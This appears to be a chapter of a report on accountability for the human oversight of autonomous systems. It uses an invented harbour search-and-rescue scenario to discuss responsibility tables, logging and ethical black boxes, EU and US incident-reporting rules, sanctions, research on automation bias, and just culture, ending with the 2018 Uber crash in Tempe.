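The key decision is how the drones avoid each other. The contractor's flight manager makes it before take-off by choosing and testing the software and setting the distance between drones. The flight manager should answer for collisions and have the power to cancel a flight if the tests go badly. The overseers should answer for problems they have time to catch, such as a drone that drifts slowly out of its area.

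### The repaired table

The corrected table assigns each decision to someone who can make it. The last column has to cover loss of contact with a machine or with the person in charge, whichever applies.

| Decision (all invented) | Who has authority | Information they receive | Forum they answer to | If contact is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a new version of the planner | Harbour authority's operations director | Seeded-fault results; known faults; list of changes | Authority's board; maritime regulator | The approved version stays in use |
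| Repair a fault in the planner | Software company's duty engineer | Logs; the overseer's report | Harbour authority, under the contract | The search coordinator assigns areas by hand |
| Start, pause or end the search | Search coordinator | Missing-person report; weather; staff on duty | Operations director; maritime regulator | The deputy coordinator takes over |
| Release a planner assignment | Vessel overseer | Proposed area; vehicle positions; ferry times | Operations director | Vehicles keep their last approved assignment; the coordinator takes over releases |
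| Set how drones avoid each other | Contractor's flight manager | Test flights; near misses | Aviation regulator | The drones avoid each other without a link |
| Stop drones in flight | Each drone overseer for three drones; any overseer for all six | Video; positions; batteries; alerts | Flight manager for drone overseers; operations director for the vessel overseer | The drones hover, then land |
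| Stop or redirect a vessel | Vessel overseer | Camera; radar; position | Operations director; maritime regulator | The vessel holds position |
| Start a dive by the underwater vehicle | Survey firm's dive supervisor | New area; cable chart; coordinator's confirmation that no divers are there | Survey firm's director; maritime regulator | At the surface, the vehicle waits; under water, only its preset limits apply |
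| Send rescue divers into the water | Search coordinator | The vehicle's area and expected surfacing time | Operations director; maritime regulator | Divers stay out of the vehicle's area |
| Pass a sighting from a drone to a vessel | Drone overseer, until the vessel overseer accepts it | Image; position; time | Search coordinator | The drone stays over the sighting; the coordinator chooses a vessel |
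| Pass three drones to the next shift | Outgoing overseer, until the next one accepts them | Positions; batteries; unresolved alerts | Flight manager | The drones land |

The table gives job titles, so the coordinator needs a list of who holds each job during a particular search. An overseer normally answers to their own managers, while the company answers to the regulator. The planner may have no regulator, so the authority's contract with the software company must give the authority a right to ask questions and receive answers. Without that right, the engineer's forum could not require answers.

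Handovers between companies need a definite moment when responsibility moves. When pilots share controls, one commonly offers control aloud, the other accepts it aloud, and the first confirms. The harbour could do the same. When a drone finds a possible swimmer, the contractor's drone overseer reads out the position and time, the vessel overseer repeats them and accepts the sighting, and the drone overseer confirms. Until that confirmation, the drone overseer still has to act on the sighting. If nobody accepts it within 30 seconds, the drone overseer calls the coordinator.

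This rule prevents the common mistake of sending a message and assuming that somebody has read it. It also keeps the vessel overseer from becoming answerable for a sighting that arrived on a screen they weren't watching. The receiver accepts only what they have heard, so if the drone overseer gives the wrong position, the vessel overseer doesn't answer for that error.

People with authority over different rows will sometimes disagree. The coordinator may want a dive to start while the dive supervisor thinks a boat is too close. The simplest rule is that a dive starts only when both agree, and either of them can stop it. Any overseer can order a drone in flight to hover, but only the flight manager or the overseer in charge of that drone can let it resume. A long stop can cause harm, since hovering drains the batteries and the missing person is still in the water. The coordinator should therefore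 decide within a few minutes whether to resume, land the drones or search another way.

Before the first search, the authority can test the table with staff from all four organisations in one room. Somebody announces a failure, such as a lost link to the vessel overseer just as a drone reports a swimmer, and everyone says what they would do next. If two people claim the same decision, or nobody does, the companies change the table. Anyone named in it should be able to object that they lack the information or time to make the decision in their row, and to refuse to sign until the companies fix the problem.

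## Keeping records and disclosing what happened

A responsibility table establishes who should answer for a decision. After an accident, the forum also needs records to find out what that person knew and did. The NTSB's preliminary account of the Austin school bus incident, for example, leaves out the images the agent saw before answering.

### What an adequate record contains

To reconstruct a decision, a forum needs six kinds of information. The examples come from the invented harbour search.

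| What the forum needs to know | What to record | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system sensed | Raw sensor data and the software's interpretation of it | A drone's image of a buoy, with the label "probable swimmer" |
| What the system did | Commands to the machine and its actual movements | The planner's assignment; the vessel's track |
| What the overseer could see and hear | A copy of the screen, with every alert and its time | A map on which a menu covers the ferry's path |
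| What the overseer did, and when | Every approval, command and acknowledgement, including any that failed | A stop command that never reached the vessel |
| Which software ran | Version, settings and limits on each machine | The planner's version number; its rule about old sightings |
| Who had authority | The responsibility table, shift list and handovers | The moment the next overseer accepted three drones |

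Records need separate entries for commands and movements because a machine may not carry out a command. At Three Mile Island, for example, a relief valve stayed open after it was signaled to close. Records should also include failed commands, since these may be the only evidence that an overseer tried to intervene.

The software entry has to cover each machine separately. A note that Knight Capital had updated its order program would have been roughly true, but it would have left out the one server the technician missed.

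### Why system logs are not enough

Suppose the harbour planner sends a vessel across the ferry's path. The overseer does nothing for two minutes, and the ferry has to swerve. The system's log shows an assignment, no override and a near miss.

The log would contain exactly these entries whether the overseer spent those two minutes reading a newspaper or watched the screen throughout but saw only "Area 4 updated" and not the ferry. The overseer would have to account for what happened in the first case, and the people who designed and approved the display would in the second. If the forum has only the system log, the overseer's inaction is the most visible fact in it, and the overseer easily becomes a moral crumple zone.

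A copy of the screen would show whether the warning was displayed, but not whether the overseer noticed or understood it. Eye tracking could show whether the overseer looked at the warning, but a person can look straight at a symbol and misread it, so the forum also has to ask the overseer what they noticed and understood.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a rehearsal of this kind of inquiry. Volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot. Other volunteers then interviewed the person involved and the witnesses, and considered their testimony alongside the robot's log. The two complement each other because people are often wrong about exact times and a log rarely contains a person's reasons.

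### Vehicle recorders and the ethical black box

Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Early recorders covered navigation, control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls, and modern ones record more than 1,000 measurements. Many cars have a simpler event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash.

When a car with automated driving crashes, investigators also need to know whether the person or the system was supposed to be driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, therefore requires an additional recorder. It logs when the system switches on or off, demands that the driver take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. If a car crashes eight seconds after a takeover demand, the recorder can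 show that the driver hadn't yet taken control, but not whether sunlight made the dashboard warning unreadable.

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder for robots and autonomous systems in general. They argued that it would be essential for establishing why a robot caused an accident and who was responsible. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. By default, the recorder saves motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds, and people's commands as they occur. When its storage is full, it overwrites the oldest entries.

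These rates suit a slow indoor robot better than a drone. In the eight seconds before the hypothetical drone collision, the recorder would save about four sensor readings and perhaps one picture. For the underwater vehicle, storage capacity is the bigger concern. At 36 entries a minute, a 40-minute dive produces 1,440 entries, and a recorder that holds fewer would erase the earliest ones before anyone could copy them.

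The draft requires a name and contact details for the person responsible for the robot, which would make it easier for a forum to identify that person. Oddly, it requires the recorder's version number but makes the robot's version number, its decisions and the reasons for them optional. It also has a field for commands from a user but none for what a remote overseer sees, although manufacturers can add their own fields.

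The draft's log also includes the robot's clock time next to the recorder's, in case the two differ. Its worked example shows why times need checking. The commands "Halt" and "Run" have the same timestamp, 08:40:27.1, even though "Run" appears among entries from more than ten seconds later. This is probably a copying error, but an investigator who sorted the entries by time would conclude that somebody had told the robot to halt and run at the same moment.

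### IEEE 7001: levels of transparency

An organisation that buys a robot needs a way to specify how much its records should reveal. The engineering body IEEE published a standard for this, IEEE 7001-2021, which IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* presents as a tool for designers and operators. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft version. It scores a system from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. In simplified form, the levels for investigators of robot accidents are:

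1. A device records the situation around the robot, for playback.
2. A log with dates and times covers sensor readings, users' commands and the robot's movements.
3. The log follows an existing standard and includes the robot's main decisions.
4. The log also includes the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers give investigators tools to visualise the log.

Each level includes the ones below it. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a buyer learns very little from a supplier's claim that a product is "compliant" and needs all five scores. In the paper's fictional examples, a robot teddy bear reaches level 2 for investigators, while a hospital cleaning robot needs level 3. The designers don't ask for a higher level because the cleaning robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn.

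The simplified levels don't mention the overseer's screen, so a drone could reach level 5 and the forum still couldn't tell whether an overseer was inattentive or badly informed. The harbour authority would have to use its own contracts to require a record of what the screen showed.

The committee also discussed whether a plain log is enough or whether people also need an explanation. The system would generate the explanation, which could introduce errors or bias. Investigators should get both and check the explanation against the raw data.

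### The Glass Box: checking a drone without opening it

Often nobody outside the manufacturer can inspect a machine's reasoning. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) adapts the Glass Box method for this situation. The method checks only what people can observe from outside, including the conduct of those who prepare the flight. People first turn a value such as safety into more specific norms, and those norms into testable requirements. They then compare what happened with the requirements and pass any violations to a forum for review.

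The paper's example is an unarmed military surveillance drone that nobody can contact in flight. Before take-off, the planners check that they have a map and suitable weather. They calculate a route that stays inside the area of operations and avoids restricted zones and electronic warfare threats, and then seek approval. After landing, a person checks the actual route against the same criteria and notes any violation in the debrief report.

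This suits the invented harbour's underwater vehicle well. The value "do not injure anyone" leads to two requirements: the search coordinator must confirm that the area is clear before release, and the vehicle must stay inside that area. Afterwards, the authority compares the time of the confirmation with the time of the release, and the vehicle's track with the map. The authority would not need to see the vehicle's code to catch a dive supervisor who released the vehicle too early.

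Verdiesen and colleagues describe their model as a toy example and acknowledge that it can't prevent violations in flight, so it doesn't supply the independent monitor that was missing during use in Verdiesen's earlier framework for weapons. The checks also work only if somebody has written the right norms. If a diver enters the area ten minutes after the release, the diver may be injured even though every requirement was met, so the forum has to examine the norms as well as compliance with them. The track is only the vehicle's own estimate of where it went, and a navigation fault could distort it. A sonar record from one of the vessels would be a useful second source.

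### The EU: logs and serious incidents

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log relevant events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months.

The Act leaves most of the logs' contents open, but when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must at least cover the period of use, the database, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Even then, a forum would know who checked a match but might not know what that person saw on the screen. Six months is also a short time to keep logs for a complicated inquiry. The harbour authority should have a rule against deleting or changing any logs, including those its contractors hold, once someone reports an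 incident.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but 10 if someone died and 2 if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

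According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the aims of reporting serious incidents include detecting risks early and ensuring accountability. The article that requires these reports was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for those systems, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

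### The US: crash reports

The US already requires companies to report some automated-vehicle crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to named manufacturers and operators when an automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before a crash until its end. They must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was struck, an airbag deployed or a vehicle was towed away. They must report many less serious crashes, such as those they expect to have caused more than $1,000 in property damage, by the 15th of the following month.

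The penalty for a late or untruthful report can reach $27,874 per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA penalised the robotaxi company Cruise for leaving a crucial fact out of its reports.

The previous version gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that this forced companies to keep staff available every weekend, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. That is a reasonable argument for a longer deadline when a regulator is looking for patterns of defects, but an investigator who needs a log before the vehicle overwrites it has more reason to want the report the same day.

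NHTSA also stopped requiring most duplicate crash reports, which had sometimes confused its staff. A second company now has to report a crash only if it has materially different information. But a company can't easily judge this without seeing the first report, and conflicting accounts may be the earliest sign of a fault in how two organisations' systems interact.

The order's definition of a crash is a more serious limit for anyone studying oversight. It requires a physical impact, so neither the Austin car that passed a school bus nor a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance would trigger a report. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents if it learns of them another way. Reports sometimes show that a remote person played a part in a crash. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla filing that classified a crash as a remote operator collision.

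The public can download the reports but can't use them to rank companies by safety. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company with better recording equipment may also report more crashes because it learns of more. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but said it does too little about underreporting.

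### Who should see what

Overseers, investigators, affected people and the public need different information, and giving everyone the full log would serve most of them badly.

An overseer needs a few relevant facts within seconds. More explanation can do harm. Winfield, Booth and colleagues cite a study in which tools for explaining a model made data scientists overconfident in it. Investigators need almost everything, including source code if the cause may lie there, and they have the time and training to use it. An injured ferry passenger needs to know that an autonomous system was involved, what it did and where to challenge the company's account. The public mostly needs aggregate figures it can compare, such as incidents per hour of operation, so it matters that the robotaxi companies refuse to publish how often remote staff intervene.

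Security, privacy and trade secrets are legitimate reasons to withhold information. If the harbour authority published how its drones authenticate a stop command, it could help someone ground them during a rescue. Publishing the drones' footage could violate the privacy of swimmers who have nothing to do with the search. Recordings of an overseer's screen can be used to monitor the overseer constantly, so the authority could delete them after a few weeks unless somebody reports an incident, and forbid managers to use them for performance reviews.

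These reasons usually justify limiting who can see the record, but not what it contains. Under NHTSA's order, for example, a company can ask the agency to keep three items from the public: the version of its automation, whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions, and parts of the written narrative. The agency still receives all three. The published data also leaves out the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number and the day of the crash. Because of confidentiality claims, outsiders may not learn which software was running or read the company's full account, two of the most useful things to know about a crash. NHTSA doesn't have to accept these claims, and it tells companies to keep them narrow.

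### Does seeing inside a system produce accountability?

In their 2018 article *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue against the assumption that people who can see inside a system can understand and govern it. Disclosure changes little if those who see the problem have no power over those who caused it. An organisation can bury the important fact in a huge release of data. Even the engineers may not understand a system whose code they can read, and the code may have changed since the decision in question. Disclosure can also expose vulnerable people, or leave individuals to do the work of a regulator. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine how a system's people, institutions and machines act together, and hold that whole arrangement to account.

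Knight Capital's 97 e-mails support them, since accurate information reached the company in good time and changed nothing.

One reply is that transparency may still be necessary, even though the argument shows it is insufficient. Winfield, Booth and colleagues go further, holding that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency. That is slightly too strong, since a court can make a company pay for damage, or punish it for refusing to explain, without learning how its software works. But a company that caused harm has a strong incentive to offer a convenient explanation, and a forum without records can't test whether that explanation is true.

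Another reply is that records can come from outside the machine. The Glass Box uses routes, approvals and weather checks. *Navigating the black box*, a review of how to govern drones that use AI, likewise concentrates on how people structure missions rather than how the software reaches decisions. Both accept much of Ananny and Crawford's argument, but they still depend on good records.

Their criticism is most convincing about publishing data and hoping that somebody acts on it. It is less convincing about disclosure to an investigator who can demand more documents, question witnesses and order changes. NHTSA's crash reports matter mainly because the agency can open a defect investigation or seek a recall.

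### One collision in three logs

Examining a whole system usually requires combining records from several organisations, whose clocks may not be synchronised. Suppose that during the invented harbour search a vessel hits a drifting dinghy and damages its rudder. The maritime regulator collects logs from the software company, the drone contractor and the harbour authority, and later obtains the authority's recording of the vessel overseer's screen.

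| Event (invented) | Source | Time in the log | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner proposes a route along the pier | Software company | 14:03:05 | 14:03:05 |
| A drone overseer sends a warning about the dinghy | Drone contractor | 14:03:10 | 14:03:30 |
| The vessel overseer releases the route | Harbour authority | 14:03:20 | 14:03:20 |
| The warning appears on the vessel overseer's screen | Screen recording | 14:04:10 | 14:04:10 |
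| The vessel hits the dinghy | Harbour authority | 14:04:25 | 14:04:25 |
| The vessel overseer orders a stop | Harbour authority | 14:04:30 | 14:04:30 |

The vessel overseer released the route ten seconds before a colleague warned about it. The contractor's clock, which timed the warning, was 20 seconds slow, so the logs show the release ten seconds after the warning and make the overseer look reckless.

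The regulator can measure the error from an earlier exchange that two organisations logged. The planner sent the contractor's system a message at 14:02:00.0, and the contractor logged its arrival at 14:01:40.4, apparently before anyone had sent it. The contractor's system replied at 14:01:40.6, and the planner logged the reply at 14:02:01.0. Subtracting the planner's time from the contractor's gives −19.6 seconds for the message and −20.4 for the reply. Averaging the two cancels the transmission delay if it was the same in both directions:

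*clock difference = (−19.6 − 20.4) / 2 = −20.0 seconds*

The planner waited 1.0 second for the reply, and the contractor's system took 0.2 seconds of that to respond, so the messages spent 0.8 seconds in transit. Even if all the delay was in one direction, the estimated difference between the two clocks is wrong by at most 0.4 seconds. A similar check shows that the authority's clock agrees with the planner's to within half a second. The release and the warning were ten seconds apart, so the regulator can tell which came first. If they had been half a second apart, the regulator would have had to leave the order undecided.

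Even in the corrected system logs, a full minute passed between the warning and the stop command, which the overseer still has to explain. The screen recording explains most of the delay. The console displayed warnings only on the vessel page, and the overseer had the planner's page open to check the next assignment, as the job required. The warning became visible 15 seconds before the collision. The overseer reacted in 20 seconds, well within the 32 seconds that the authority had planned for, but the vessel had already hit the dinghy. If the warning had appeared one second after the drone overseer sent it, the overseer would have had 54 seconds to stop the vessel.

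The recording would also have settled the earlier accusation without any arithmetic, because it uses the same clock as the authority's log and shows the warning appearing 50 seconds after the release.

The authority can make the next inquiry easier by setting every clock to satellite time and sending one test message to all the systems before each search. Anyone can then read the differences between the clocks from the logs. The underwater vehicle's clock may drift while it is out of contact, so the survey firm should compare it with the others each time the vehicle surfaces.

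## Investigating failures and sanctioning bad decisions

After the collision in the hypothetical harbour search, the maritime regulator knows that a warning about the dinghy took 40 seconds to reach the vessel overseer's screen. It still has to decide whether anyone acted badly, what should happen to them, and whether the harbour authority has fixed the console. If the regulator starts with punishment, the people who could explain the collision have a reason to keep quiet.

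### The order of work

The response to a failure has five steps, shown here for the harbour collision:

1. *Secure the evidence.* The regulator orders all four organisations to keep their logs and recordings before anyone updates the software.
2. *Investigate the causes independently.* Investigators who work for none of the four organisations find that the console displayed warnings only on the vessel page.
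3. *Judge conduct.* A forum compares what each person did with what they could have done, given their authority, information and time. The overseer had another page open because the job required it. The manager who accepted the console without testing it has more to explain.
4. *Impose consequences.* The authority compensates the dinghy's owner and has to change the console. It may also pay a fine.
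5. *Verify the repair.* Someone other than the console's supplier sends test warnings while overseers have other pages open, and times their reactions.

Some actions can't wait for this sequence to finish. The regulator might keep the vessels in port from the first day as a precaution, before deciding whether anyone was at fault.

Aviation separates investigating the causes of an accident from judging people's conduct. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation. In the US, the NTSB can't fine or prosecute anyone, and a court hearing a claim for damages can't use the board's conclusions about probable cause as evidence. Witnesses therefore have less to fear from talking to investigators. But a court or prosecutor has to establish many of the facts again, often years later.

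Conduct is hard to judge once everybody knows the outcome. The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether someone else with the same training might well have acted the same way in that situation. An organisation that runs seeded-fault tests can answer this with data. If nine out of ten overseers miss a warning on a page they don't have open, dismissing the one who was on duty does not make another collision any less likely.

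### What sanctions are for

A sanction is a formal negative consequence, such as a fine, a lost licence, dismissal or prosecution. In *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, Shavell discusses deterrence, incapacitation, rehabilitation and retribution as functions of sanctions. Withdrawing a drone contractor's licence incapacitates the contractor, which can't cause more harm while grounded. Compulsory retraining is an example of rehabilitation. Retribution gives people what they deserve, whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour.

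Economists have a simple rule for deterrence:

*penalty = harm / chance of being caught*

Suppose a careless firm causes 2 million in harm and has a 25% chance of being caught. The penalty should be 2 million / 0.25 = 8 million, so that the firm expects to pay 2 million on average, equal to the harm. If the penalty were only 2 million, the firm would expect to pay 500,000 and would have no financial reason to spend 1 million on a safeguard that would prevent 2 million in harm.

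Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply this reasoning to the extra damages that US courts can add to compensation. They argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award such damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A drone that falls on a crowded pier is impossible to hide, so full compensation may be enough to deter. But if a remote agent's wrong answer appears only in the company's own logs, an outsider may never learn of it, and the case for a larger penalty is stronger.

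The rule also justifies lower penalties for firms that report themselves. A firm that always reports is certain to be caught, so its penalty should be 2 million, while a firm that hides the harm should pay 8 million if somebody finds out. On average, both firms pay 2 million, so a regulator that wants more reports should charge the firm that reports slightly less than the full harm.

### Where the deterrence rule fails

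A penalty can only change decisions that the penalized person is able to make. If two drones will collide in 8 seconds and the overseer needs 32 seconds to intervene, no fine will make the overseer fast enough. Fining them would put them in a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for a failure they couldn't prevent, and might lead their colleagues to halt every drone at the slightest doubt. The penalty should fall on whoever chose the collision-avoidance software.

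Firms that can't pay are also hard to deter. If the careless firm has only 3 million in assets, it can lose no more than that to a fine of 8 million. Its expected penalty is then at most 750,000, so it again expects to save money by skipping the safeguard, which costs 1 million. Regulators can require insurance or a deposit before the firm starts work, or hold a larger company in the supply chain liable for the firm's failures. Insurance preserves the incentive to take care only if the insurer charges careless firms more.

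Prohibitions and suspended permits suit some failures better than an exact fine. Deaths and injuries have no obvious price, and although courts put figures on them when awarding compensation, a figure alone can make a death look like a business expense. Other failures injure no one, as when a driverless car passes a stopped school bus while no child is crossing. The car still exposed someone to a risk, and a regulator that waited for measurable harm would act too late.

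Usually nobody knows the chance that a firm will be caught, and the firm can change it. A large fine for a crash gives the firm more reason to avoid crashes, but also more reason to get rid of the log. Concealment therefore needs separate penalties, severe enough that a firm loses less by being honest.

The penalty needed for deterrence may also differ from the one justified by retribution. Diamond (1997), in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages for Reckless Disregard*, points out that US law reserves punitive damages for outrageous behaviour, so an accident caused by ordinary negligence is not supposed to trigger them. A penalty set with both purposes in mind can fall between the two amounts, above both or below both. So the formula is useful for checking whether a penalty is far too small, but it can't determine what somebody deserves.

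### Does accountability make overseers more careful?

The deterrence rule assumes that people act differently when they expect to answer for their decisions. Psychologists have tested this on people using automated aids, building on evidence that the aids make people less watchful.

Skitka's NASA report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task with 100 events that needed a response. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions, but it gave no prompt for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges contradicting the aid were always accurate. Students with the aid still gave more correct responses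 overall, 89 compared with 84, so removing it would have been a poor remedy.

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used a similar task to test whether accountability would help. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for something narrower, such as response time, did not have the same benefit. If the harbour authority judged its overseers by how quickly they cleared alerts, it would therefore encourage speed rather than checking.

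The effect is harder to find among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation failed. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. An experimenter's instruction may also have added little because pilots already answer for every real flight.

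Other results are also mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched for targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Accountability removed the extra errors that came with the less reliable aid. But researchers found no difference when they reminded people using AI to choose job candidates that the final decision was their responsibility, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Information about the system's error rates and biases could help these users.

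Timing and audience probably explain part of the variation. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested three predictions about people who have to justify their views. People who know their audience's view and haven't committed themselves tend to adopt it. Those who don't know the audience's view criticise their own reasoning in advance. Those who have already committed themselves concentrate on defending their position.

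An overseer should know before the shift that someone will ask about their decisions, but not which answer a manager would prefer. If no one asks until after a collision, the overseer will mostly defend their decisions. An overseer who expects to be questioned and knows that the manager dislikes delays may approve more assignments.

### Judging the decision or the result

The body that holds an overseer to account can judge them by how they made a decision or by how it turned out. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock favored judging the process, under certain conditions, in their 1999 research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. People think most carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, concerned with how people decide, and entitled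 to ask about their reasons.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a later review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), describes some benefits of holding people accountable for their process. People search for information more thoroughly when they have to justify their process, and they are less likely to keep funding a failing project just because they have already spent a lot on it. One proposed explanation is that being judged only by results is stressful and may make people rigid, while people judged by their methods know they are safe if they use a defensible one.

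Patil and colleagues also find two weaknesses in these experiments. Most didn't tell participants what counted as a good process, so they had to think of something that would satisfy anybody, whereas an overseer with an official checklist can just tick the boxes. The experiments also tended to offer participants judged on their process a respectful interview, while some of those judged by results got only a bonus for being right. Part of the benefit may have come from being treated as someone worth listening to.

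*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments, with 1,080 participants, that compared judging people by their outcomes with judging them by their process. It found no significant overall difference. People judged by outcomes did better on complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, while people judged by process did better on simpler ones, by 0.96. All nine were laboratory experiments, and the results varied widely even within each group. The split also depends on how the reviewers rated the tasks, and they counted thinking up ideas for a new product as a simple one.

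Judging decisions by their results may also work better under uncertainty. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty (2017)* argues that earlier studies mostly used stable tasks, in which good methods fairly reliably lead to good results. In its forecasting tournament, holding people accountable for outcomes made them more accurate. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen state the result of their experiments in their title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*.

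For an individual overseer, though, results contain very little information. In the harbour search, 50 of the planner's 10,000 assignments are wrong. An overseer who handles 20 assignments in a shift will meet no wrong ones in about 90% of shifts:

*0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90*

Someone who approves everything without looking will therefore have a perfect record on most days. The authority's 50 wrong assignments over a year give a regulator much more evidence. It makes sense to judge overseers mainly by what they checked and how well they detect seeded faults, and to judge the organisation also by its results.

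People can manipulate judgments of both outcomes and process. Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* is about intelligence analysts, but its examples apply more widely. At the food company Heinz, managers earned bonuses only when profits rose, so they shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to make each year look better than the last. Judging by process can turn into a ritual in which people spend their effort on looking rigorous.

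Tetlock and Mellers also warn that pressure may only change which errors people make. If the evidence is ambiguous, an analyst blamed for missing the last threat will report more threats without becoming better at recognising them. The same would happen to an overseer disciplined for one miss. The authority can check for this by counting false alarms before and after the discipline. If these rise along with the hit rate, the overseer has probably just lowered their threshold for raising an alarm.

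Some banks combine the two approaches. They reward traders for profits made within set risk limits, but can fire a trader who breaks those limits, even if the trader made money. The harbour could likewise treat a skipped check with the dive supervisor as a breach, even if no diver was in the water.

### Punishment and just culture

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

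The US responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report errors and hazards to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish pilots. The aviation regulator, the FAA, also agrees not to fine a pilot or suspend their licence for a violation they report within ten days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

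This approach is part of what aviation calls a "just culture". A 2014 EU regulation defines this as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

The best argument for not punishing people who report their mistakes is that an organisation can't fix problems it never hears about. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, had received about 15 reports in the previous year and received more than 900 in the next. The increase was too large to be explained by worse performance, so almost all mistakes must have gone unreported under the old law. Because the number of reports depends on people's willingness to make them, a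 rise doesn't show that safety has got worse, and voluntary reports can't measure how often an error occurs.

The case for punishment is strongest when someone knowingly takes a serious risk with other people's lives. An overseer who watches a film while an alarm sounds has not made an honest mistake. If the overseer goes unpunished, careful colleagues may conclude that they don't need to be careful, and the people injured may reasonably feel that the organisation is protecting its own staff. An employer can also abuse the idea of just culture by calling its own bad decisions "learning opportunities".

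The disagreement is partly about who decides which mistakes were honest. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues that who decides matters more than exactly where the line between honest mistakes and negligence is drawn. A manager who bought the faulty console shouldn't decide whether the overseer who used it was negligent.

Confidential reporting and punishment can coexist if they cover different things. The harbour authority could promise never to discipline overseers based on their own reports of near misses. The promise would not cover injuries, falsified records or deliberately disabled stop controls. A company should not get the same protection for a hazard it already knows about, because it has the power and money to fix it. Remote assistance companies could adopt the same policy, so that an agent who is unsure about an earlier answer has a reason to say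 so before a car acts on similar advice.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over if necessary.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to prevent false alarms. The operator got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

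Nobody could have reacted to that alert. But the NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. Her defence disputed that she had been watching the television programme streaming on it.

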